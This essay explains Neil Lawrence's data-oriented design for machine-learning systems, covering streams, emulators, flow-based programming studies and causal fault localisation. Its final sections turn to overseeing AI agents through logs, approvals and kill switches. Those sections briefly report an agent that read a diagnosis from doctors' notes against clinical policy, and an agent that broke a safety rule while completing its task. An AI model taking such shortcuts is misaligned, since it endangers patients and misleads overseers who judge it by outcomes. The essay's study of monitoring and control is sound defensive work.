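Lawrence's main example is a hypothetical app like SafeBoda, which allocates motorcycle taxis in Kampala. A rider called Anne opens the app and sees how soon a driver could reach her. She enters a destination and sees a price, which must not change after she confirms. The system then chooses her driver.

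| Decision | Information used | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival estimate | Anne's location and the locations of nearby drivers | 50 milliseconds |
| Price estimate | Anne's location and destination, and nearby drivers' availability and current destinations | 50 milliseconds |
| Driver allocation | Whatever is needed to minimise the transport cost of the journey | 2 seconds |

The cost of the journey depends on which driver takes it, but choosing a driver can take 40 times the time available to show a price in the app. The pricing component therefore has to estimate the result of that choice before the system makes it.

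In the service-oriented version, the pricing service fetches information about drivers and makes this estimate inside its own code. Lawrence says that nobody can find out what data it depends on without reading through that code. Suppose the allocation team starts to avoid drivers who are near the end of their shifts. More distant drivers now take some journeys, so the old price estimates are too low. The allocation team may not know that its change caused this error.

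In the data-oriented version, ride requests, driver locations, prices and allocations are all streams. The streaming system also joins records from different streams, for example matching a request from Anne's neighbourhood with the positions of drivers there in the same minute. The allocation team can see from the graph that pricing relies on an approximation of the team's output. Changing the allocation rule would still make the prices wrong, but the team would know whom to warn.

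Lawrence chose a Ugandan company partly because he wants a small team of engineers to be able to maintain this kind of system safely. Otherwise, he argues, poorer countries will have to rely on technology from richer ones, which will tend to be designed for richer countries' problems.

### Hypothetical streams

Lawrence would declare the pricing component's estimate of the allocation as a hypothetical stream. This is a stream that a component needs but can't read, because the events are in the future or the data will arrive too late. Only a prediction can supply it, ideally with an error bar. The engineer who declares the stream specifies what inputs the prediction may use, how quickly it must arrive and what decision it is for. In another of Lawrence's examples, a share trader declares a stream of prices T days ahead, where T depends on when she expects her returns.

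The declaration links the prediction to the real stream it stands in for, so software can compare the two once the real data arrive. Suppose the ride-hailing company wants its arrival estimates to be wrong by less than two minutes on average. A bridge closes, and the average error over the last 500 rides rises to five minutes. The system can start retraining the model automatically, even if nobody at the company has heard about the bridge. Engineers can also replace the model without redesigning the system, because the declaration describes the prediction they need without specifying a model.

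Automatic checking works less well when the real data never arrive. If Anne thinks the price is too high and closes the app, the system never allocates her a driver, so there is no true cost to compare with the estimate. The company can check its prices only for riders who accepted them, and those riders are more likely to have received prices that were too low. The comparison could therefore make the model appear to underestimate costs even if it was right on average, and retraining on those rides alone could push prices up.

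Predictions can also affect one another. The drivers' app recommends where to wait for work, and when drivers follow its recommendations, they change the arrival times that another model predicts. Lawrence calls this the closed loop problem and says it needs its own analysis.

### Milan, Amazon's language for streams

In *Modern Data Oriented Programming*, a talk from May 2019, Lawrence argued that languages such as SQL were unsuitable for modern machine learning data. He wanted languages with built-in monitoring of data quality and models' decisions. His team at Amazon built one called Milan, with Tom Borchert as its principal engineer. Programmers write Milan programs with a library for the language Scala, which translates them into an intermediate language. A compiler then turns that into an application for Apache Flink, a stream-processing system.

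The intermediate language is a stream algebra, a set of operations that turn streams into other streams, much as addition turns numbers into another number. In simplified notation, the app's pricing might be:

prices = f(join(requests, drivers), θ)

From this line, software can determine that prices depend on requests, drivers and a set of parameters. Borchert considered the algebra the main difference between Milan and Apache Beam, a more mature tool that also lets programmers run one program on different streaming systems.

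Teams could use standard modelling tools with Milan, as long as code outside the system's view did not store global state. They could combine services only if the algebra described the connection. The software needs this description to run, so it has to stay correct, unlike a hand-drawn diagram, which soon goes out of date. Lawrence also hoped that engineers could recompile the algebra around one decision, such as Anne's price, and derive new tests for it.

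Milan seems to be dormant. Amazon created its public repository in November 2019, and as of January 2024 the last change was in April 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. There may have been later work. The description on GitHub lists several compilers "in various states of maturity". Companies can still build recorded streams with Kafka and Flink, but they would need another way to describe the whole system in one language.

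### Progression tests and emulators

Programmers use regression tests to check that a change to the code has not broken something that used to work. Lawrence's progression tests check that a change in the world has not done so. Engineers can't write all of them in advance, because other teams may later repurpose a service. With recorded streams, they can add a test after deployment by connecting it to the relevant stream. A simple test would flag unusual prices, and another might check whether riders in different neighbourhoods pay similar prices for similar journeys.

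Lawrence proposes "hypervisor" systems to supervise deployed models and detect when they need retraining or restructuring. These would combine statistical tests with dashboards and anomaly detection. He wants software, rather than engineers, to create and update most of the tests.

Hypervisors could also use emulators, which are statistical models of other models or programs. Suppose the company wants to know what would happen if one driver in ten stopped work early. Running the two-second allocation program 100,000 times, one run after another, would take more than two days. Engineers could instead run it a few hundred times, fit an emulator to the results and use the emulator for the remaining cases. The emulator would also estimate the uncertainty in its predictions. Lawrence's team at Amazon worked on Emukit, a software package for building emulators.

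Lawrence's larger aim was to use emulators to study chains of decisions. Cabrera and colleagues describe a "shadow system" with one emulator for each component, which could measure how far the deployed system had departed from its design. They say researchers first need better ways to fit emulators automatically and combine their uncertainties. For instance, a driver's arrival time might have a standard error of 3 minutes and the journey time one of 4 minutes. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is √(3² + 4²) = 5 minutes. But heavy rain could delay both, and if the errors always rise and fall together, the standard error is 3 + 4 = 7 minutes, so a shadow system that assumed independence would underestimate the uncertainty.

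Lawrence proposed "a form of fusion" of Emukit and Milan in his Auto AI talk for the *UK Systems Research, Virtual Seminar Series* in November 2020. He tentatively called it "Milemukit" and hoped to test it on real problems with Data Science Africa. Three years later, Cabrera and colleagues still described shadow systems as a concept that needed case studies, and only one of the 45 deployed systems they reviewed used its shared data for monitoring.

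### Objections to the design

Exposing data creates privacy and security risks. A stream of ride requests could reveal where Anne lives and when she is away, and an intruder who altered it could change how other components behave. Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that some systems will have to restrict access. They also suggest removing identities before data leave the local device, as one crowd-monitoring system does with Wi-Fi signals from phones. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, could also help, but it is often too slow for small devices. Restricting access hides some of the data that the architecture was meant to expose, but a restricted record is still more useful to an investigator than no record, because someone with permission can read it.

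Keeping streams also costs money. If 10,000 drivers each send a 100-byte location record every second, the company collects 86 gigabytes a day, or about 32 terabytes a year, before backups. Lawrence proposes deciding for the system as a whole which data to keep, when to save a snapshot and what to recalculate later. This would save money, but engineers can't reconstruct a decision without its inputs. A sensible compromise might be to keep the driver locations behind each price and delete most of the others.

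The first two principles are also in tension. Cabrera and colleagues recognise that the simplest way to keep a shared record is to put it in one place, but they prefer to divide it among many devices because of the demands of scale, speed, security and limited resources. An engineer trying to trace a price might then need data from a phone that is switched off. Storing copies on several devices would help, but it would take more storage and create more places from which data could leak. Cabrera and colleagues accept that full decentralisation isn't always necessary, and a company that already has a data centre probably has little reason to attempt it.

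Engineers also have much more experience running services than running data-oriented systems. They know what to measure in a service, how to add capacity and how to find the cause of a slowdown. Cabrera and colleagues say that data-oriented systems still need comparable knowledge and a guide to choosing tools. The architecture also does not stop components from adapting to one another's mistakes, so correcting a road detector could still force other teams to retrain their models.

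## Tests of data-oriented architecture and its bearing on reliable AI

Lawrence's group at Cambridge has since tested parts of this design. It built small programs in both styles and compared the code, surveyed systems that other people had deployed, and tried to trace faults through recorded data. It wrote the data-oriented programs using flow-based programming, which J. Paul Morrison introduced in the 1970s. A flow-based program is a graph of processing steps joined by data streams, and the programmer defines the connections outside the steps. Engineers now use this approach mainly for networked devices such as sensors.

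### Four programs, each written both ways

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Flow Based Programming*, Paleyes and colleagues wrote four small applications twice, once as flow-based programs and once as services. The applications were a system for matching riders with drivers, a micro-blogging site, an insurance claims processor and a film playlist builder. They wrote each version in three stages. The first had only the basic functions, the second added code to collect data, and the third added a model or statistic that used the data, such as a prediction of how long a rider would wait. They compared the resulting 24 codebases on four measures.

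| Measure | Adding data collection | Adding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in code | Services grew by about the same amount or less | Flow-based versions grew less in three of the four applications |
| Maintainability score, from 0 to 100 | Flow-based versions lost more points in all four | Flow-based versions lost 1 to 4 points; two of the service versions lost 4 and 5 |
| Cognitive complexity | Lower in the flow-based version in all four | Little change, so still lower |
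| Components added or changed | Fewer in the flow-based version in all four | Fewer in the flow-based version in all four |

Cognitive complexity is a score computed from the code's control flow, such as its branches and loops, and meant to reflect how hard the code is for people to follow. After data collection, the flow-based version scored no more than half as high as the service version in three of the applications.

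The ride application shows why fewer components had to change. To train a model of waiting times, the program must save the request and the drivers' positions when it allocates a driver. It must also save the actual wait, which becomes available only at pickup, in another part of the code. Paleyes, Cabrera and Lawrence (2021) first tried this application in *Towards better data discovery and collection with flow-based programming*. They could collect all of this data from one place by having the program traverse its own graph, whereas in the service version they had to edit the code in several places.

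However, the code that traverses the graph is complicated, which lowered the maintainability scores. The codebases averaged only 314 lines, so one complicated routine had a large effect. A ready-made traversal tool would remove most of that complexity, and in a program of 100,000 lines the routine would barely affect the scores.

In both designs in the earlier trial, collecting the data also changed the code far more than adding the model did. Paleyes and colleagues suggest this is one reason people prefer improving models to improving data. The finding fits Lawrence's complaint that data work gets too little attention, though it comes from a single application.

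These results favour flow-based programming only modestly. The count of changed components compares unlike things, because a component is a stream or a processing step in one design and an API or a database routine in the other. The researchers did not measure how long programmers took to understand or repair the code. They also wrote both versions themselves, which could have biased the comparison. It is somewhat reassuring that they reported a more mixed result than they had expected, since they had thought flow-based programming would be clearly better.

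They left speed, resilience, scaling and security out of the study, although these are the main reasons companies choose services. A fairer test would run two full production systems side by side, but they thought no business would pay for it. *Towards Maintainable and Explainable AI Systems with Dataflow* (2023), a Cambridge doctoral thesis that Lawrence supervised, addresses some of what the study left out. It describes Seldon Core v2, an open-source platform for running models that follows the data-oriented design, and measures the design's performance overhead.

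### How many deployed systems work this way

The survey by Cabrera and colleagues started from 34,932 papers about machine learning in the real world. Automatic filters reduced these to 5,559, and one researcher cut them to 101 by reading abstracts and skimming the text. A search of papers citing those 101 added two more. Two researchers then read all 103 and kept 45, each describing a deployed system.

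In the 2023 preprint, 27 of the 45 systems (60%) fully used a shared data model, in which components work from common streams or databases. Only 15 (33%) fully used data coupling, in which components don't call each other directly. Decentralisation was the least popular principle, and 29 systems (64.4%) stored their data centrally. The final version appeared in a journal as *Machine Learning Systems* (Cabrera, Paleyes and colleagues, 2025).

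The doctoral thesis concludes from this work that the principles "widely permeate" modern machine learning engineering. That conclusion is fair for shared data, but more than half of the systems did not use data coupling at all.

The adoption of data-oriented architecture also doesn't show that it helps. Most papers about deployed systems never mention it, so Cabrera and colleagues had to judge from each description whether the design happened to follow it. Engineers often had other reasons for their choices. Breakthrough Listen, a search for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, follows all the principles, but it has to handle about a petabyte of telescope data a day, which one machine could hardly do. The survey did not compare how often the systems failed or how quickly engineers repaired them. It also excluded projects that never reached deployment, and the researchers based their final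 selection criteria partly on the principles.

A prosthetic hand is one of the systems that count as using both shared data and data coupling. Its software reads nerve signals and moves the fingers, and its parts exchange data through queues. But the hand processes the data as they arrive and stores none of them, so an engineer could not later find out why a finger had moved the wrong way. The adoption figures do not show whether a system keeps its data, which is what matters to an investigator.

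### Using the graph to reason about causes

If a system does keep its data, engineers may be able to do more than read through them. Paleyes, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs* that the graph of a flow-based program can serve as a causal model. In such a model, each variable depends on its direct causes and some random noise:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is a data stream, PAᵢ are the streams that feed the component producing it, fᵢ is what the component does, and Uᵢ is noise that is independent of the noise elsewhere. The probability of everything in the system then splits into one factor per stream:

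P(x₁, …, x_d) = ∏ p(xᵢ | paᵢ)

Researchers who study causes in medicine or economics usually have to guess which variables affect which. In a flow-based program, the designers have already drawn a graph of how data flows between components, and no component may have an input that the graph omits.

Because each factor describes one component, an engineer can replace one without changing the others. Paleyes, Guo and colleagues imagine Alice, a scientist at an online coffee retailer, who has built a more accurate demand model. She worries that other components have adapted to the old model's errors, as the cyclist detector did to the old road detector. With the causal model, she could substitute her new forecasts and calculate how the rest of the system would respond before deploying anything. But the other factors come from past data, so the answer would be unreliable if her forecasts went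 well outside the old range. In later work, the group listed this use as still needing a demonstration.

The graph is complete only for connections inside the software. Events outside the software can also link streams. In the ride-hailing app, heavy rain increases requests and slows drivers down. If the app has no weather stream, the noise in those two inputs is not independent, and the model may wrongly estimate how one affects the other.

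### Finding a planted bug

In *Causal fault localisation in dataflow systems*, Paleyes and Lawrence (2023) tested the idea on faults. Once someone notices that a system's output has changed, their method compares data from before and after the change.

1. Measure the shift in the output Y with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p(y)‖q(y)), where q is the old distribution and p the new one. It is zero if the two are identical.
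2. Find the component that produced Y and compare p(y | inputs) with q(y | inputs). If the same inputs now lead to different outputs, the component itself has changed.
3. Score each of its input streams by how much that stream contributed to the shift in Y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the components that produced those streams, until the search reaches the data that entered from outside.

The scores are Shapley values, which divide a total among several causes by averaging over the orders in which they could have occurred. Suppose a bug alone would raise the average insurance payout by £30, larger claims alone would raise it by £10, and the two together raise it by £50. The bug adds £30 if it comes first and £40 if it comes second, so it scores £35. The larger claims add £10 or £20 and score £15. (The scores in the experiments measure a change in a whole distribution, so they are not in pounds.)

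In the main example, a program sorts car insurance claims into high and low value, sorts the low-value ones into simple and complex, and calculates the payouts. Paleyes and Lawrence altered the component that separates simple from complex claims so that it called every claim simple. The payouts shifted, and they ran the method on the recorded streams. One run gave these scores:

| Stream | Score | Share of total |
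|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 0.0163 | 50.3% |
| Complex claims | −0.0081 | 24.9% |
| Payouts for simple claims | 0.0031 | 9.5% |
| Incoming claims | 0.0014 | 4.3% |
| Five other streams together | | 11.0% |

The stream of simple claims scored highest. Only one component writes to it, so a developer would know where to look. The same component's other output scored second highest, so the component at fault accounts for about three quarters of the total. Each stream's share is the size of its score divided by the sum of all the sizes. Paleyes and Lawrence call these shares probabilities and suggest that developers use them to judge how confident the method is, but the experiment doesn't show that a stream with a 50% share is the culprit half of the time.

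They ran five experiments. In the second, they left the insurance program alone and raised the claimed amounts by 50%, and the method correctly identified the incoming data as the cause. In the third, they slowed one step of an earthquake dashboard by half a second to one second to test whether the method could find a loss of speed. The last two each changed one of the two inputs to a DNA analysis program. They repeated each experiment 20 times with random inputs, and the correct stream or component had the highest average score in all five. These averages don't show whether the method found the fault in every run.

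The researchers say the method is not ready for production. None of their graphs had more than 20 nodes, whereas modern software can have hundreds or thousands. The method requires a graph without loops, and it assumes that something else has already detected the shift. The researchers planted one fault at a time and did not compare the method with a simpler one, such as plotting every stream before and after the change. On a graph of nine streams, an engineer might find the bug that way in a few minutes. The method would be most valuable on large graphs, but nobody has tested it on them.

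### Agents that act faster than people can check

Lawrence now applies these ideas to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks such as sending messages or placing orders. His lecture *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era* treats the debt as a practical question of who can explain, stop or override an automated system when it goes wrong. In the slides, he warns that agents' actions "happen faster than review".

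In *Agentic AI and Security*, a talk given in June, Lawrence (2026) estimates that people speak at about 2,000 bits a minute and that machines communicate at about 600 billion, or 300 million times as fast. The ratio exaggerates the difficulty of supervising machines, since most of those bits are not decisions. But even a much slower agent can act faster than people can supervise it. If it places one order a second and a manager checks on it every hour, it can place 3,600 orders between checks.

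The same talk introduces "agentic debt", which builds up when an organisation delegates work without making clear what the agent may decide. Much of a company's judgement is unwritten. Experienced staff may know always to send one kind of refund to a manager, even when the written rule is to approve it. An agent that has only the written rule will approve the refund. Lawrence wants companies to write down such exceptions before they automate the work. He also wants a record of each agent's inputs, tools, outputs and approvals. The test in his lecture is whether someone can say "what changed, why, and who approved it".

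His group has begun to build software for this. In *Mitigating Intellectual Debt in AI Systems*, Cabrera Jojoa, the survey's lead author, presents a library called DOAgent. Its agents communicate through a shared file or database. For every decision, the library saves what the agent observed and what it chose, and can also save the tools the agent used and any reasoning it wrote down. The library also saves the state of the environment after each step and links it to the decision that led to it. Other software can then reconstruct a chain of events from the records alone, whether the agent follows fixed rules or uses a language model.

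In the demonstration, several agents explore a small grid together. The library uses the records to count the squares each agent discovered and identify wasted moves. This shows that the record-keeping works, but gives little evidence about agents with access to email or a company's accounts, whose possible actions are much harder to list. Cabrera Jojoa does not report that the records made any agent more reliable.

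### What a record can reveal about an agent

In a report on a Berkeley conference, *You cannot send an AI agent to jail*, Sadki (2026) describes a hospital example from Emily Zhu of Scale AI that shows what such records could add. An agent had to identify acute kidney failure from laboratory values, as the clinical policy required, but it read the diagnosis in the doctors' notes instead. Its answers could be correct, so an accuracy test would miss the problem, but a list of the data it had read would reveal it immediately. The shortcut would matter most for a patient whose doctors had missed the diagnosis, because the notes would be wrong even though the laboratory values were right.

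The list would not show why the model preferred the notes, and running the model again would only repeat the answer. A company that rents a language model from another firm usually can't examine the model's parameters either. The reasoning that DOAgent saves may help, but the model produced that text too, and it can leave out what actually determined the answer.

Fault localisation is hard to apply to agents for a related reason. It compares how a component behaved over many similar cases before and after a change. This could work for an agent that handles thousands of refunds, if the company reduced each case to a few numbers such as the amount and the decision, but not for an agent that deletes a database once, because a single event is not a shift in a distribution. Agents also work in a loop of acting, reading the result and acting again. Engineers could give every step its own place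 in the graph, as DOAgent's linked records do in effect, but with three streams per step the graph would pass 20 nodes at the seventh step.

A record also cannot show that an agent has the right objective. Sadki quotes Hao Sun of Ohio State University on an agent that completes its task but breaks a safety rule on the way. If the feedback rewards only completion, the next round of training may reinforce the unsafe behaviour. Every entry in the training log could still be accurate. Someone would have to know that the rule mattered and think of a progression test that checks the log for violations.

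### Stopping an agent and answering for it

Logs help after an event, but stopping an agent requires control over its actions before they take effect. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in language model applications, points out that an agent may finish an action before anyone can review it. It therefore recommends authorising actions in advance, giving agents a budget of actions, and making it possible to interrupt agents and undo their actions. Lawrence's similar list includes restricted permissions, rate limits and kill switches. He would let software contain a problem at once, for example by freezing an account, but leave the repair to people.

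A data-oriented design could make some of these controls easier to add. An ordering agent might write its proposals to one stream, while the component that places orders reads only from a second stream of approved proposals. A simple program between them could pass orders below £1,000 and hold the rest for a manager. It would also need a daily limit, because several small orders could add up to a costly mistake. A service could enforce the same limits at its interface, but the streams also keep the proposals, including the rejected ones, available for study. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the action, since a shop can cancel an order but can't recall a confidential email that somebody has read.

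Lawrence also wants agents to be able to answer "I don't know" and then stop or ask for help. DOAgent has a field to record this answer, but getting a model to give it at the right time is harder than recording it. Cabrera Jojoa describes experiments in which language models wrote working code from instructions that people could not understand. He takes this as evidence that the models can't judge when to decline. But they may instead have recovered the meaning from fragments, which would be a useful skill. Either way, a company can't assume that an agent will answer "I don't know" when it should.

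In August 2026 Lawrence (2026), who by then also worked with the company Trent.AI, called AI safety "an accountability problem" in *Viable Systems, Judgment, and AI Safety*. He distinguishes accounting, which computers do well, from accountability, which needs a person with authority and judgement. By that standard, a DOAgent record that names "team-a" as the owner of a decision is only accounting unless team A could have prevented the decision and will suffer some consequence for it. Sadki reports that Lawrence told the conference it was "absolutely disastrous" to make people sign off a system they have never seen and do not understand.

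Lawrence's remedy is that anyone who delegates authority should have a good model of whoever receives it. This seems too strict if it means understanding how the work gets done. Patients who don't understand surgery still let surgeons operate, because they can rely on qualifications, past results and the threat of a lawsuit. Lawrence could reply that an AI agent, unlike a surgeon, has no career to lose. Of those three safeguards, an agent can supply only past results, and a company needs reliable records to judge them. Past results are also a guide only to similar work, so a company that has seen an agent handle a thousand refunds well still knows little about what the agent would do with access to the payroll.
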